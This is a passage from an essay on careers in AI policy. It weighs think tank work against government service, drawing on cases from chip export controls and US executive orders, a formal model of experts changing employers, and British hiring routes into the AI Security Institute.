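The final rule differed from Khan's brief mainly in its treatment of finished chips. The president of SemiAnalysis, a consultancy, told The Wire China that one of the biggest surprises was the decision not to sell AI chips to China at all. Treasury officials had argued for keeping China dependent on American technology for longer, a position closer to Khan's brief on chip sales than the final rule was. In 3D InCites' *Revamping U.S. Export Controls to Benefit the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021), a representative of SEMI, the equipment makers' trade association, had already criticized the idea of selling chips while restricting equipment, pointing out that the arguments for selling chips, such as earning foreign revenue and keeping China dependent, applied equally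 to equipment. The administration ended up restricting both, which was not the outcome SEMI had hoped for.

Some of the policy would probably have come without CSET. President Trump's first administration restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019. In 2020 it began using the foreign direct product rule, which lets Washington control goods made abroad with American technology. It also pressed the Netherlands to limit sales of the most advanced lithography machines. The House Foreign Affairs Committee was considering new controls on chips in October 2020, while the Commerce Department carried out its own review of advanced technologies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Committee Considering New Semiconductor Export Controls* (2020). Further limits on equipment were therefore likely under almost any president.

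A near-total ban on advanced AI chips was much less likely to happen anyway, but in the brief Khan had advised against going that far, so it is hard to credit CSET's published research with the ban. The research may have mattered more by persuading officials that chips were a practical way to slow China's progress in AI, and that influence would be hard to see in the details of the rule.

CSET's people mattered a great deal, but by then they were working for the government. Khan, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Jason Matheny had all joined the administration by 2021. Chris McGuire, who had directed research at the national security commission while on loan from the State Department, joined them. According to a Carnegie Endowment history of Biden's China policy (2026), McGuire and Chhabra worked with economic staff at the National Security Council to identify chokepoints and find the legal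 means to use them. A committee of senior officials approved their general approach by the summer of 2021. The first plan was ready late that year, but Treasury and Commerce wanted milder controls and chipmakers lobbied hard, and the argument went on for most of 2022.

If Khan and Chhabra had stayed at Georgetown, they could have written memos about that argument but not taken part in it. They might not have known about it, since the administration kept much of the work secret to hide its scale from China. The case is therefore good evidence that research can prepare people to make policy, but fairly weak evidence that they can make it from outside government.

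Later officials have changed the controls repeatedly. The Biden administration tightened them in 2023 and 2024. In its last days it added the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for AI chip exports to all but 18 close allies (ITIF, *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership*, 2025). Trump's second administration rescinded that rule and, in August 2025, lifted a ban on selling China two less powerful AI chips in return for 15% of the revenue.

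### RAND and the 2023 executive order

RAND's part in President Biden's executive order on AI comes closer to influencing policy from outside government, because the researchers involved stayed at RAND. How much they contributed is disputed. Senator Ted Cruz's letter to RAND cites a Politico report that Jeff Alstott and colleagues gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, on the safety and security of advanced AI. RAND's spokesman described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Both accounts may describe the same documents, but there seem to be no public copies to check.

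RAND's public proposals are easier to find. Matheny, by then its chief executive, gave a Senate committee his views in March 2023 (Matheny, 2023, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*). At a Senate hearing that September, Alstott made the six recommendations that Cruz later found in the order (Alstott, 2023, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*). The three witnesses at that hearing were Alstott from RAND, Allen from CSIS and Dewey Murdick from CSET, all of which are policy research organizations (U.S. Senate, 2023, *Senate Hearing 118-136*).

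The match between Alstott's six recommendations and Biden's order is weaker evidence than Cruz suggests. Alstott testified on 19 September, and Biden signed the order less than six weeks later, on 30 October. A White House order of that size takes months to prepare, so much of the text probably existed before the hearing. If RAND had already sent in drafts, Alstott may have been recommending provisions he had helped to write. Or RAND and the White House may both have taken up ideas that were common among AI policy researchers that year.

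Section 4 required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop safety standards. It also required companies to tell the government when they trained certain powerful models and to share the results of safety tests. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, the section also imposed record-keeping and reporting duties concerning foreign customers of American cloud computing services.

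But the order went well beyond section 4. The summary in AGORA, CSET's database of AI laws and policies, also mentions privacy, discrimination by algorithms, job losses and the government's own use of AI (AGORA, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, 2023). The White House would almost certainly have issued an order on AI without RAND. Even the cloud provisions built on an order that Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. RAND's drafts may well have affected which models companies had to report and what they had to tell the government. That influence may have been important, but it was much smaller than writing the whole order.

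Someone inside government could have written similar provisions, since Buchanan was advising the White House on AI at the time and understood the subject. But he had a whole order to help with, and ready-made text from RAND would have saved time, so RAND's role was perhaps closest to supplying extra staff. Alstott and Matheny had both worked in that White House, though, and a newcomer without that experience couldn't easily have done the same.

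The order lasted less than fifteen months, until Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. An April 2024 RAND paper, quoted in Cruz's letter, had said the order "could be overturned by a new president" and advised Congress to consider permanent legislation. Congress had passed none by the time Trump returned.

Some ideas from Biden's executive order on AI came back in a weaker form. In May 2026, Fortune's *Trump’s AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era policies* (2026) described a sharp turn in an administration that had attacked Biden's safety rules. Trump rejected a draft order on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it, and signed a scaled-back version on 2 June, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. The order sets up a voluntary review of advanced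 models before release, lasting up to 30 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Biden's.

The new order is largely about AI-enabled hacking, and AI models' growing ability to find security flaws probably did more to revive the idea than any draft from 2023, though RAND might claim a little credit for this too.

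### Testimony on chipmaking tools in 2025

Several of the officials who built the chip controls have since returned to think tanks. Khan moved from the National Security Council to advising the commerce secretary on AI, and is now a fellow at IFP, a Washington think tank (IFP, *Saif Khan*). McGuire joined the Council on Foreign Relations, and on 20 November 2025 he testified to a House subcommittee about gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment. In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) called for stronger controls, which he considers one of the most powerful US tools in the technological competition with China. A witness from another think tank agreed that the gaps were large (Foundation for American Innovation, *Export Control Loopholes*).

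On 2 April 2026, a bipartisan group of two senators and a representative introduced a bill to tighten controls on chip-making equipment and get allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match them. The bill's aims, described in FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026), are close to what McGuire had asked for less than five months earlier. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reviews four legislative proposals to close gaps in the controls, on matters such as remote access to restricted chips.

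The testimony may have helped, but the subcommittee had already titled its hearing "Export Control Loopholes." Republicans on the full committee had been pressing for tighter controls for years, and in August 2025 the administration had made it harder for foreign chipmakers to send American equipment to their factories in China. Members who already want a bill choose witnesses who will support one. The witnesses could still add detail, such as which machines and parts the existing rules missed.

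The bill's introduction is also a modest achievement. Stand-alone bills rarely pass, as 80,000 Hours points out, and most policy changes have to be attached to legislation that Congress must pass, such as the annual defense bill. McGuire would have a stronger claim if Congress enacted a provision on a particular part that he had identified and nobody in government had noticed.

Outsiders with technical knowledge ought to be unusually valuable at the moment. By September 2025 the National Security Council had lost much of its staff and specialists were leaving the Commerce Department. A former official told The Wire China to "imagine trying to build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". Think tanks can supply the missing expertise, but the specialists who left were also the people most likely to understand a technical memo and know what to do with it.

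### What an outsider can't do

A think tank has no legal authority. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, decides which chips need an export license. A think tank researcher can tell the bureau that a chip is dangerous but can't stop shipments. Her influence depends on persuading officials who have the authority to act, and those officials may change jobs soon afterward.

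A think tank researcher also works without most classified information. The Pentagon's fears about how fast China's military was catching up helped make the case for the 2022 controls, but an outsider without a clearance would have had to guess at the evidence. The problem could get worse under the 2026 testing scheme. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* warns that participating companies will presumably learn how their own models scored, but the public won't. A researcher recommending safety rules may then know less about the models than the companies she wants to regulate.

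Government secrecy can also keep outsiders from commenting before a rule takes effect. The October 2022 controls came as an interim final rule, which an agency can put into effect before inviting comments, according to *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*. Nvidia and the other chip companies had access to senior officials throughout, while an analyst at a small think tank had to wait for the published text.

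Much of a policy's effect depends on what officials do after they announce it. Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule by designing two chips, the A800 and H800, that stayed within its limits. For months officials argued in private about what to restrict next. Commerce wanted to allow a chip roughly equivalent to the A800, according to a person The Wire China interviewed, but the other agencies and the White House refused. In October 2023 Commerce banned both chips. Thea Kendler, who helped run the controls, says officials had to keep updating the rules because the information they relied on kept changing. An outsider could have pointed out the problem with the A800 the day it went on sale, but would not have been in the meetings where officials decided what to do about it.

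Above all, officials have to be willing to listen. On Think Tanks' *Not influential but useful* describes researchers who argued against the 2003 invasion of Iraq and warned that it could bring long-term instability. The American and British governments invaded anyway. The Wire China reports that in 2025 Trump treated export controls as something to trade in negotiations with China, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made his case to the president in person. An outside researcher with excellent evidence on chip exports could do little about either. Someone inside the administration could at least have argued the point, though she might also have lost.

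One large advantage of working outside government is time. Officials mostly rely on what they knew before they took the job, and Moss says they lack the space to think about big changes, though they are better than outsiders at judging what is feasible. This suggests that outside work is most likely to replace a government job before anyone in government has been assigned to a problem, and least likely once several agencies are fighting over it. CSET fits this pattern quite well. Its researchers were useful on chips from Georgetown in 2019, but by 2021 they were more useful in the White House.

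### Why success is hard to count

Andrew Selee, a former executive vice president of the Woodrow Wilson Center, has said that if the standard for think tanks is getting policy implemented, "most would probably fail most of the time". The publisher's description of his guide to think tank strategy, *What Should Think Tanks Do* (2013), calls the ways think tanks achieve and measure impact "fuzzy and underexplored". Moss compares the work to venture capital rather than index investing. A venture capitalist expects most investments to fail and a few to pay for the rest, while an index fund investor gets roughly the average return every year.

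A newcomer who judges her own prospects by a think tank's annual reports will be much too optimistic. Suppose that each project has a 3% chance of changing a policy and that a researcher finishes two a year. After ten years and 20 projects, her chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46%, so more than half of equally able researchers would have changed no policy. But a think tank with 50 such researchers would finish 100 projects a year, with a 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%, chance of at least one success. It could describe a success in nearly every annual report.

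Venture capitalists also eventually learn which investments paid off, but think tanks often don't learn which of their efforts worked, partly because of the way people like Moss work. He leaves the credit to officials, so he seldom talks about what his memos achieved, and the officials have no reason to mention him. If his method works perfectly, the idea appears in the public record as the official's own. An outsider who did nothing would leave the same record, and could still hint that she had been influential behind the scenes.

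Moss occasionally talks about his organization's impact to raise funds and help it grow. Other think tanks presumably do the same, so the successes that become public tend to be those that were useful for fundraising. Shared successes make any count even less reliable. AEI's *Investing in Ideas Influencing Policy* (2023) acknowledges in a footnote that coalitions of nonprofits often helped with the reforms that think tanks claim. If five organizations worked on the same law and each listed it in its annual report, adding up the reports would count that law five times.

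Public activity is poor evidence of results. Moss told Policy Unstuck that reports and events are often "credibility theatre", in which people show that they can share a stage with someone important. Think tanks probably track reports, media appearances and hearings because they are easy to count.

Some cases have better evidence. An official with no stake in the matter may confirm that a memo changed her decision. Dated drafts can show whether a provision appeared before or after an outsider suggested it. A specific detail that appears in both a proposal and a rule, such as an unusual threshold, is stronger evidence of influence than a shared general aim like "control advanced chips", which dozens of people had in mind. Much of this evidence comes out only years later, through interviews or requests for government records, which is too late for a researcher choosing a job.

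Even when someone's influence on a policy is proven, 80,000 Hours warns that it can be hard to tell whether the policy was good or bad overall. In 2022, Treasury officials feared that cutting off China's supply of chips would push it to build its own chip industry. If they were right, the controls that some people claim credit for may turn out to have been a mistake.

Moss suggests that if a think tank interviewer has published an article in a well-known newspaper, the applicant should say she enjoyed it and ask what he was trying to achieve. Some interviewers will admit that nothing came of it, and others can name the Senate aide who called and explain what changed in the bill. Moss would worry about interviewers who seem to think that getting into the newspaper was the goal.

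## What changes when a researcher moves into government

When a think tank researcher takes a government job, her expertise moves from the think tank to the agency. Whether this improves policy depends on which organization could make better use of her and who else would have done each job. She also has to consider whether she could go back.

### A model of an expert who changes employers

*Going Into Government* (Hübert, Rezaee and Colner, 2021) uses a formal model to study experts who leave an interest group for a government that disagrees with it. It opens with the example of healthcare.gov, the American health insurance website, which crashed at its launch in October 2013. Only 1% of the 3.7 million people who tried to register in the first week succeeded. President Obama turned to his chief technology officer, Todd Park, who had come from the technology industry.

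In the model, a policy has a position, such as how strict a rule is, and a quality, such as how well it works. The government and the group want different positions, but both value quality. Quality takes expertise, which the group has and the government mostly lacks. The group can therefore offer a well-made policy that is closer to the group's position, and the government can accept it or write its own.

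Before any of this, an expert who works for the group decides whether to join the government. If she does, quality becomes harder for the group to produce. It becomes easier for the government to produce, but only if the government also pays to set up an office that can use her skills.

Hübert and colleagues deliberately give her few reasons to take the job. She agrees with the group about everything, can't change the government's aims, and gets no extra pay or career advantage. She moves only if she values the improvement in quality more than she dislikes the change in position.

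A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect on the group. The government's ideal policy is 0 and the group's is 1. Each side loses the square of the distance between the policy and its own ideal. Each unit of quality adds 1 to each side's payoff, but producing it subtracts *c* from the group's payoff, where *c* is more than 1. The government can't produce quality itself, so if it refuses the group's offer, it sets policy at 0 with no quality and gets a payoff of 0.

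To get the government to accept a policy at *x*, the group has to make up for the government's loss of *x*², so it supplies exactly *x*² units of quality. The group's own payoff is the value of that quality, minus its loss from distance, minus its costs:

*x*² − (1 − *x*)² − *cx*².

This is highest when *x* = 1/*c*, where quality is 1/*c*². With *c* = 2, policy is at 0.5 and quality is 0.25. If losing the expert raises *c* to 4, policy falls to 0.25 and quality to about 0.06, so the group moves policy only half as far as before.

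But the expert has no reason to move in this version, because her payoff, which is the quality minus her loss from distance, falls from 0 to −0.5. The government gains nothing either. Policy is closer to what it wants but lower in quality, because the group always supplies just enough quality to make its offer acceptable. Hübert and colleagues call this the weak policy-maker case, and in their model the expert never moves in it.

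The expert may want to move if the government can use her skills. Suppose it can produce a policy at 0 with a quality of 1.5 with her help, for a total cost of 1. Outbidding the government would cost the group far more than it could gain, so the group gives up. The expert loses 1 because the policy is far from her ideal, but she gains 1.5 from its quality. In this example, she would accept the job whenever the government's own policy had a quality above 1.

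| | Policy | Quality | Expert's payoff | Group's payoff | Government's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She stays with the group | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| She moves, but the government can't use her | 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.5 | −0.75 | 0 |
| She moves, and the government can use her | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Hübert and colleagues write that the expert's move makes the group worse off, which is true when the government can't use her. When it can, the group in this example loses all its influence but is still better off, because it gets a good policy without paying for it.

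In the full model, the government can also become a serious rival without driving the group out. The group then has to offer better quality and a more moderate position. The expert gains from this as long as she helps the government a lot and her departure doesn't damage the group too much.

The result holds only if the researcher doesn't change the government's aims. If she brings them closer to the group's, the group gets more of what it wants. Critics of the Horizon fellowships feared roughly this, and the model can't show how often it happens.

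### How well the model fits think tanks

The group in the model is more like a chipmaker or an AI company than like CSET. Companies have commercial aims that the government may not share, and they can trade information for concessions. Think tanks often largely share the goals of the officials they help, and they rarely withhold a good draft to win a concession.

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff 2006) describes something closer to ordinary think tank work. In its theory, lobbyists give information, political intelligence and free labor to legislators who already agree with them, to help those legislators do more rather than to change anyone's mind. RAND's drafts for President Biden's executive order on AI look a lot like this. If a researcher at such an organization joins the government, she doesn't weaken an opponent, since there isn't one. She does the same kind of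 work for the same ends from a different office, so the move matters only if it changes how much she gets done.

Under the model, a think tank that shares the government's aims would also have no reason to do any work. The group in the model produces quality only to win concessions, because the effort outweighs the benefit to the group. In practice, a think tank produces quality because donors pay for it.

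The example fits better if the group is an AI company and the researcher comes from a think tank that shares the government's aims. The company loses nobody, so *c* stays at 2. Suppose the government could write a modest policy of its own with the researcher's help, worth 0.1 to it after subtracting the effort involved. The company can still get policy set at 0.5, but it now has to offer a quality of 0.35 instead of 0.25. Even if the government never uses the researcher's draft, having it available forces the company to offer higher quality.

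The government might get a similar benefit without hiring her. The model builds on Hirsch and Shotts's *Policy Development Monopolies* (2018), which considers what decision makers can do when only one organization can develop good proposals. They can build their own capacity, but they can also encourage competition from developers with different preferences. A think tank provides some of that competition when it publishes a workable alternative to a company's proposal.

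However, an agency that can get free drafts from RAND may not try very hard to find the money for a specialist of its own. According to *Strategic Legislative Subsidies* (2019), another formal model, policymakers sometimes deliberately induce lobbyists to provide this kind of help.

### Whether the government needs her more

The usual argument for moving is that the government lacks people who understand AI, so one more expert adds more there than at a think tank that already has dozens. An October 2026 Federal News Network commentary gives this reason in its title, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it*.

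There is good evidence that the government is short of expertise. The federal center that tests advanced AI models gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article on ABC News. GovAI alone spent more than $10 million in 2025. In a 2014 survey that Hübert and colleagues cite, most federal executives said they couldn't recruit the best employees, and almost 40% said an inadequately skilled workforce was hindering their agency's mission.

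Much of the newer evidence is about agencies that use AI rather than regulate it. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, which draws partly on interviews with current and former technologists from eight agencies, lists a shortage of capable staff among the things slowing adoption. The Internal Revenue Service lost dozens of people who worked on AI in 2025 and has no clear plan to fill the gap, according to CDO Magazine's *GAO Warns IRS Lacks AI Talent and Strategy Amid Staff Cuts* (2026). We can't infer much about the office that writes chip rules from a tax agency's shortage of AI developers.

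Her contribution also depends on who would do each job if she didn't. GovAI has so many applicants that it could probably replace a departing fellow with someone nearly as good. If an agency can't fill a post, the job will stay vacant unless she takes it. But a Senate committee or a White House office may have plenty of capable applicants. 80,000 Hours thinks one good hire can make an especially big difference in state governments, where staffs are small and often short of technical knowledge. State jobs are also generally less competitive than federal ones.

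80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* adds that implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than good ideas. It cites the major opioid laws that Congress passed in 2016 and 2018, after which deaths kept rising through 2022. The laws dealt mainly with prescriptions, while illegally made fentanyl was driving the increase. The example is odd because it suggests that Congress needed better analysis of where the problem was heading, which a think tank could have provided.

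A bigger difficulty is that an agency short of experts may still be unable to use one, as in the weak policy-maker case. The AI testing center has had trouble even keeping a director. Collin Burns lasted less than a week in April 2026. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Syzov, 2026, in Ukrainian) relays a Washington Post report that the administration pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which it was in conflict. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026).

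By November the center had stopped publishing its research, and the administration had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some people think closer ties to the president could bring the center more attention and money. But a researcher who joined to publish independent safety tests would have had a frustrating year.

Budget cuts and layoffs can leave an agency short of experts and make the remaining ones less useful. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* argues that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting effort, depleted agencies' technical capacity in 2025 and made their cautious culture even more cautious. An expert who joins such an agency may find that nobody wants to approve anything new. Before accepting an offer, she could ask what happened to the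 office's last few recommendations.

A researcher who succeeds in government can also do more damage than one who succeeds outside it. 80,000 Hours warns that a harmful policy is much harder to reverse than a misguided think tank report. Someone who is unsure whether her proposal would help might be wise to let other researchers criticize it before she can carry it out.

### Time to think

Other former officials agree with Todd Moss that government leaves little time to think. P. J. Crowley, who worked at the Center for American Progress and later became an assistant secretary of state, said that officials work within boundaries that others have set, while a think tank researcher starts with "a blank piece of paper." A former official in the State Department's policy planning office recalled that nobody there learned anything new after arriving.

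If that is typical, a researcher who enters government too early will have little knowledge to draw on, and one who stays too long will run out. This matters more in AI than in slower fields. A specialist on a treaty from the 1990s can probably rely on old knowledge for a long time, but someone who last had time to study AI models in 2023 would be badly out of date by now.

Officials learn on the job which agency has to approve a rule, whose objections will stop it and what is politically possible that month, all of which are hard to learn from reports. A researcher has more time than an official, but if she has never worked in government, she may spend it perfecting a proposal that no office has the authority to carry out.

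The evidence for this is mostly what former officials remember. Their accounts are believable, since most had no obvious reason to exaggerate how little they learned, but nobody seems to have measured the effect. The accounts suggest alternating between research and government work, with enough time outside government to learn something worth taking into it.

### If the important decisions come soon

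Some people expect the most important choices about AI to be made within three to five years. If they are right, a researcher who spends two years at a think tank and another year getting into an agency may arrive too late to influence them.

How much a newcomer loses by working at a think tank first depends heavily on timing. Suppose that she could enter government in one year by applying now, or in three years by working at a think tank first, and that important decisions are spread evenly over time.

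| Period in which decisions are made | Years inside if she applies now | Years inside after a think tank | How much more effective the think tank must make her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 3 | 1 | 3 times |
| 20 years | 19 | 17 | About 1.12 times |

Over 20 years, spending two years at the think tank is worthwhile if it makes her about 12% more effective in government. Over four years, it has to make her three times as effective, which is a large improvement to expect from writing reports. The required improvement would be smaller if she also influenced policy while at the think tank.

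The usefulness of a year in government depends heavily on where she spends it, which the calculation ignores. 80,000 Hours generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step, because reaching a senior one usually takes a long time. A junior analyst who joins an agency now may still be far from the important decisions in four years, so she will often arrive late whether she enters now or later. For people who expect key decisions within three to five years, 80,000 Hours suggests quicker ways in, such as fellowships, congressional staff jobs and shorter degrees. Its February 2026 newsletter *Many AI policy careers won't matter* again warned such readers against long prerequisites like PhDs.

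Its advice is still that some preparation is usually worth the time. The field is small, and people more often overestimate than underestimate how long they need to become useful. It makes an exception for anyone who is highly confident that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, is fairly likely by 2027. That advice dates from late 2025, so the equivalent date for someone choosing now would be about 2028.

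The evidence that policy can change suddenly is stronger than the evidence for any particular date. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In June 2026 the Commerce Department effectively made Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models with an export control directive, then lifted the restrictions the same month. A researcher who applied for a government job in response to that directive would have arrived too late to affect it.

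People already in government don't necessarily influence its decisions. According to Syzov, the AI testing center did not play a central role in the dispute over Anthropic's models, although its job is to assess models. It was also not among the agencies named in July for a new White House program on security flaws.

A crisis can also bring outside experts into government quickly, as when COVID-19 turned specialists who had studied biosecurity for years into trusted advisers. *Building AI surge capacity* (Institute for Law & AI, 2025) proposes preparing for something similar in AI, so that the government could rapidly mobilize technical experts for a national security emergency. Researchers could then stay at a think tank and still be available in an emergency. This is still a proposal, and ordinary hiring is a poor substitute. In September 2026, the federal cybersecurity agency had about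 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, 2026).

### Whether think tanks keep people out of government

Think tanks can be pleasant places to work, while government jobs often come with long hours, low security and high turnover. This may be a problem if government needs the same people more. A researcher who planned to spend two years at a think tank may stay longer because there is always another interesting report to write.

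Think tanks are hardly outbidding the government for AI experts. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says federal pay tops out at around $250,000, a fraction of what industry offers AI specialists, and CSET offers its fellows less than half that maximum. If high pay is keeping AI experts out of public service, AI companies are a more likely cause than think tanks.

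Hübert and colleagues find that if the group pays its expert more to stay, it keeps her, but the higher pay raises its costs and it still ends up with less influence. They also find a non-financial reason to stay. If several experts could take the government job, one who would gain by moving typically prefers that a better-qualified colleague take it, because she gets better policy that way and the government gets the stronger expert.

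Nobody seems to have counted the researchers who turned down government jobs because they preferred their think tanks. Junior researchers usually have to move on anyway, so the worry that researchers will stay put mainly concerns established ones with secure funding. They are also the people an agency would find hardest to replace.

Think tanks may make government service more attractive by giving people somewhere to go afterwards. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) studied American state laws that restricted former legislators from representing private interests before the government. By comparing states that adopted these laws at different times, it found that fewer new candidates entered politics where the laws applied. Researchers considering an agency job are not much like candidates for a state legislature, but they too may be more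 willing to take a risky job if they know they can find another afterwards.

### Who can go back

A researcher on secondment can return most easily, because her employer holds her post. She can find out whether she likes government without giving up much, though the think tank may have to manage without her for a year. A senior researcher who resigns to become a political appointee has no such guarantee, but think tanks usually welcome people with government experience. However, the appointment may tie her to one party.

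Similarly, a research assistant who takes a congressional job can probably return to a think tank, perhaps in a better post, but she can't easily become nonpartisan again.

How easily civil servants can leave government depends on the work they have been doing. *Foot Out the Door*, a study of federal personnel and lobbying records, finds that employees are more likely to leave for lobbying if they have acquired policy expertise and work close to political decisions. An export control specialist therefore probably has more outside options than a colleague in a routine administrative job. Returning is harder, because agencies are hiring so few people that a career official who leaves to try think tank work may wait a long time for another government post.

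A permanent resident gives up little by joining a think tank, since the main government jobs open to her are a few in Congress. She can reconsider if she becomes a citizen. A citizen who would be happy in either job could reasonably take the one that would be harder to get later, which is now often the government job.

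## How the route works in Britain and the European Union

In Washington, a researcher's chance of a senior government job depends a good deal on elections, because each new administration appoints thousands of officials. Britain has far fewer political appointments. A new prime minister chooses ministers, nearly all from Parliament, and the ministers bring in special advisers, who are political staff on the public payroll. Recent governments have had somewhat more than a hundred special advisers at a time. Permanent officials run the departments before and after the election. Similarly, in the European Commission, the EU's executive, commissioners and their private offices normally change every five years, while the officials who draft the laws stay.

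The senior civil servant for AI still had a leading role after the prime minister changed in July 2026. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, scrapped the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had run AI policy, and moved most of its work to a new business department, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, left her post. But Ollie Ilott, who had been DSIT's interim director general for AI, was soon leading a new AI Taskforce at the center of government, as Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported. Burnham and his predecessor, Keir Starmer, both belong to the Labour Party, so it was easier for an official to stay on than it would have been after a change of party.

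A British think tank director who becomes a special adviser usually has no posts to give junior colleagues, whereas an American director who becomes an assistant secretary can bring some with her. But a researcher who has earned a British official's trust doesn't lose that contact at the next election. She may lose it sooner, because British officials often move to other departments.

### Ways into the British government

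Departments must normally fill civil service jobs on merit, after a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates this hiring, can make exceptions when the needs of the service justify them. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes exceptions as a way for departments to get highly specialist skills for a fixed period. A specialist who wants to stay after that will normally have to win an open competition.

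Ministers pick their special advisers personally, without a competition, and the advisers leave when the minister does. Party loyalty counts for a lot, so a think tank close to the governing party is a much better place to get noticed for these jobs than a nonpartisan one like GovAI.

Outsiders can also work in a department while keeping their jobs elsewhere. Asiya Khan of the University of Plymouth joined a DSIT team on AI risk part-time through one of the department's fellowships, according to DSIT, and moved to what is now the AI Security Institute when the department reorganized. Companies sometimes pay for such placements. Horton (2025), in *Meta funds $1 million search for AI talent to boost UK government*, reported that Meta had given $1 million to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, so that experts could spend 12 months in a DSIT team from January 2026.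 The conflict of interest is milder because these fellows were to build software for the public sector rather than write policy, but DSIT was also responsible for AI rules.

Think tanks employ few people in Britain. Oxford University Careers Service's *Think Tanks* puts their number at about 150 and their total staff in the low thousands, which may not be much more than RAND employs alone. Many recruit only people with a master's degree or a doctorate. The careers service also says that people commonly start in academia, government or a charity and move to a think tank later.

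### The AI Security Institute as an employer

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models for the British government and studies how to make them safer. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched it as the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and it took its present name in February 2025. It is the obvious government employer for someone leaving GovAI's London office.

In 2024, AISI told the Civil Service Commission that the specialists it wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying. Ordinary civil service hiring couldn't match that speed. The two bodies tried "class approvals", which let AISI hire a small number of people without open competition as long as the roles and selection methods stayed within agreed limits. Candidates still had several technical and behavioral interviews. The commission monitored the results, allowed DSIT more exceptions and later extended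 the approach to other organizations.

The one-week figure is unlikely to be AISI's own hiring time, because few people could complete all its hiring steps and checks in a week. AI Security Institute's *Careers* gives no timetable but describes the process. Applicants for technical jobs send a CV and a short statement, complete one or two skills assessments and then have two to four interviews. Applicants for other jobs, including policy jobs, have the same number of interviews and sometimes a presentation or a take-home task. Successful candidates also need a criminal record check and basic security screening before they start.

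The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays its technical staff a civil service salary plus an allowance. Its *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team* lists the levels.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £40,850 | £24,150 to £34,150 | £65,000 to £75,000 |
| 4 | £48,540 | £36,460 to £46,460 | £85,000 to £95,000 |
| 5 | £63,165 | £41,835 to £51,835 | £105,000 to £115,000 |
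| 6 | £76,475 | £48,525 to £58,525 | £125,000 to £135,000 |
| 7 | £76,475 | £68,525 | £145,000 |

At the top level, the allowance makes up 47% of the total. A policy analyst probably can't expect it, so her pay is likely to be closer to the base column. The special hiring arrangement probably doesn't help her much either, since DSIT justified it by the shortage of people with specialized AI and technical skills. AISI is therefore a fast-moving and well-paying employer mainly for people who can test models, while someone whose strength is writing about regulation will find it more like the rest of the civil service.

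The nationality rules also favor technical applicants. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. For other jobs, applicants must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example through Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain (Britain's permanent residence) or settled status for EU citizens. A Canadian or Indian citizen with permission to work in Britain can qualify for a policy job, but an American usually can't until she becomes a permanent resident.

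Security vetting can also be an obstacle. Some jobs need only basic screening, but the two lower levels of national security vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who moves to London from abroad for a one-year post at GovAI will still be about a year short of the lower requirement when the post ends.

### Moves between GovAI and the government

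Some of GovAI's fellows and Research Scholars from 2025 have gone to AISI. Other scholars that year went to organizations including Microsoft and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that advises the British government on extreme risks, including AI and engineered diseases. GovAI doesn't say how many people took each path, so it's unclear how often the route works.

GovAI arranged secondments to DSIT and the OECD for Research Scholars who wanted direct experience of policy work. These could be part-time or full-time, and there were more of them than in the year before. Two of the secondees supported the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit. GovAI's *Research Scholar* notice lists government secondments among the things earlier scholars have done. A newcomer has to get the post first, and GovAI planned for only 18 to 20 scholars in 2026.

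AISI has also been willing to take people on loan. In 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it advertised a technical job lasting 12 to 24 months with a salary of £85,000 to £135,000. It offered the job as a temporary appointment without open competition, a loan from another part of government, or a secondment.

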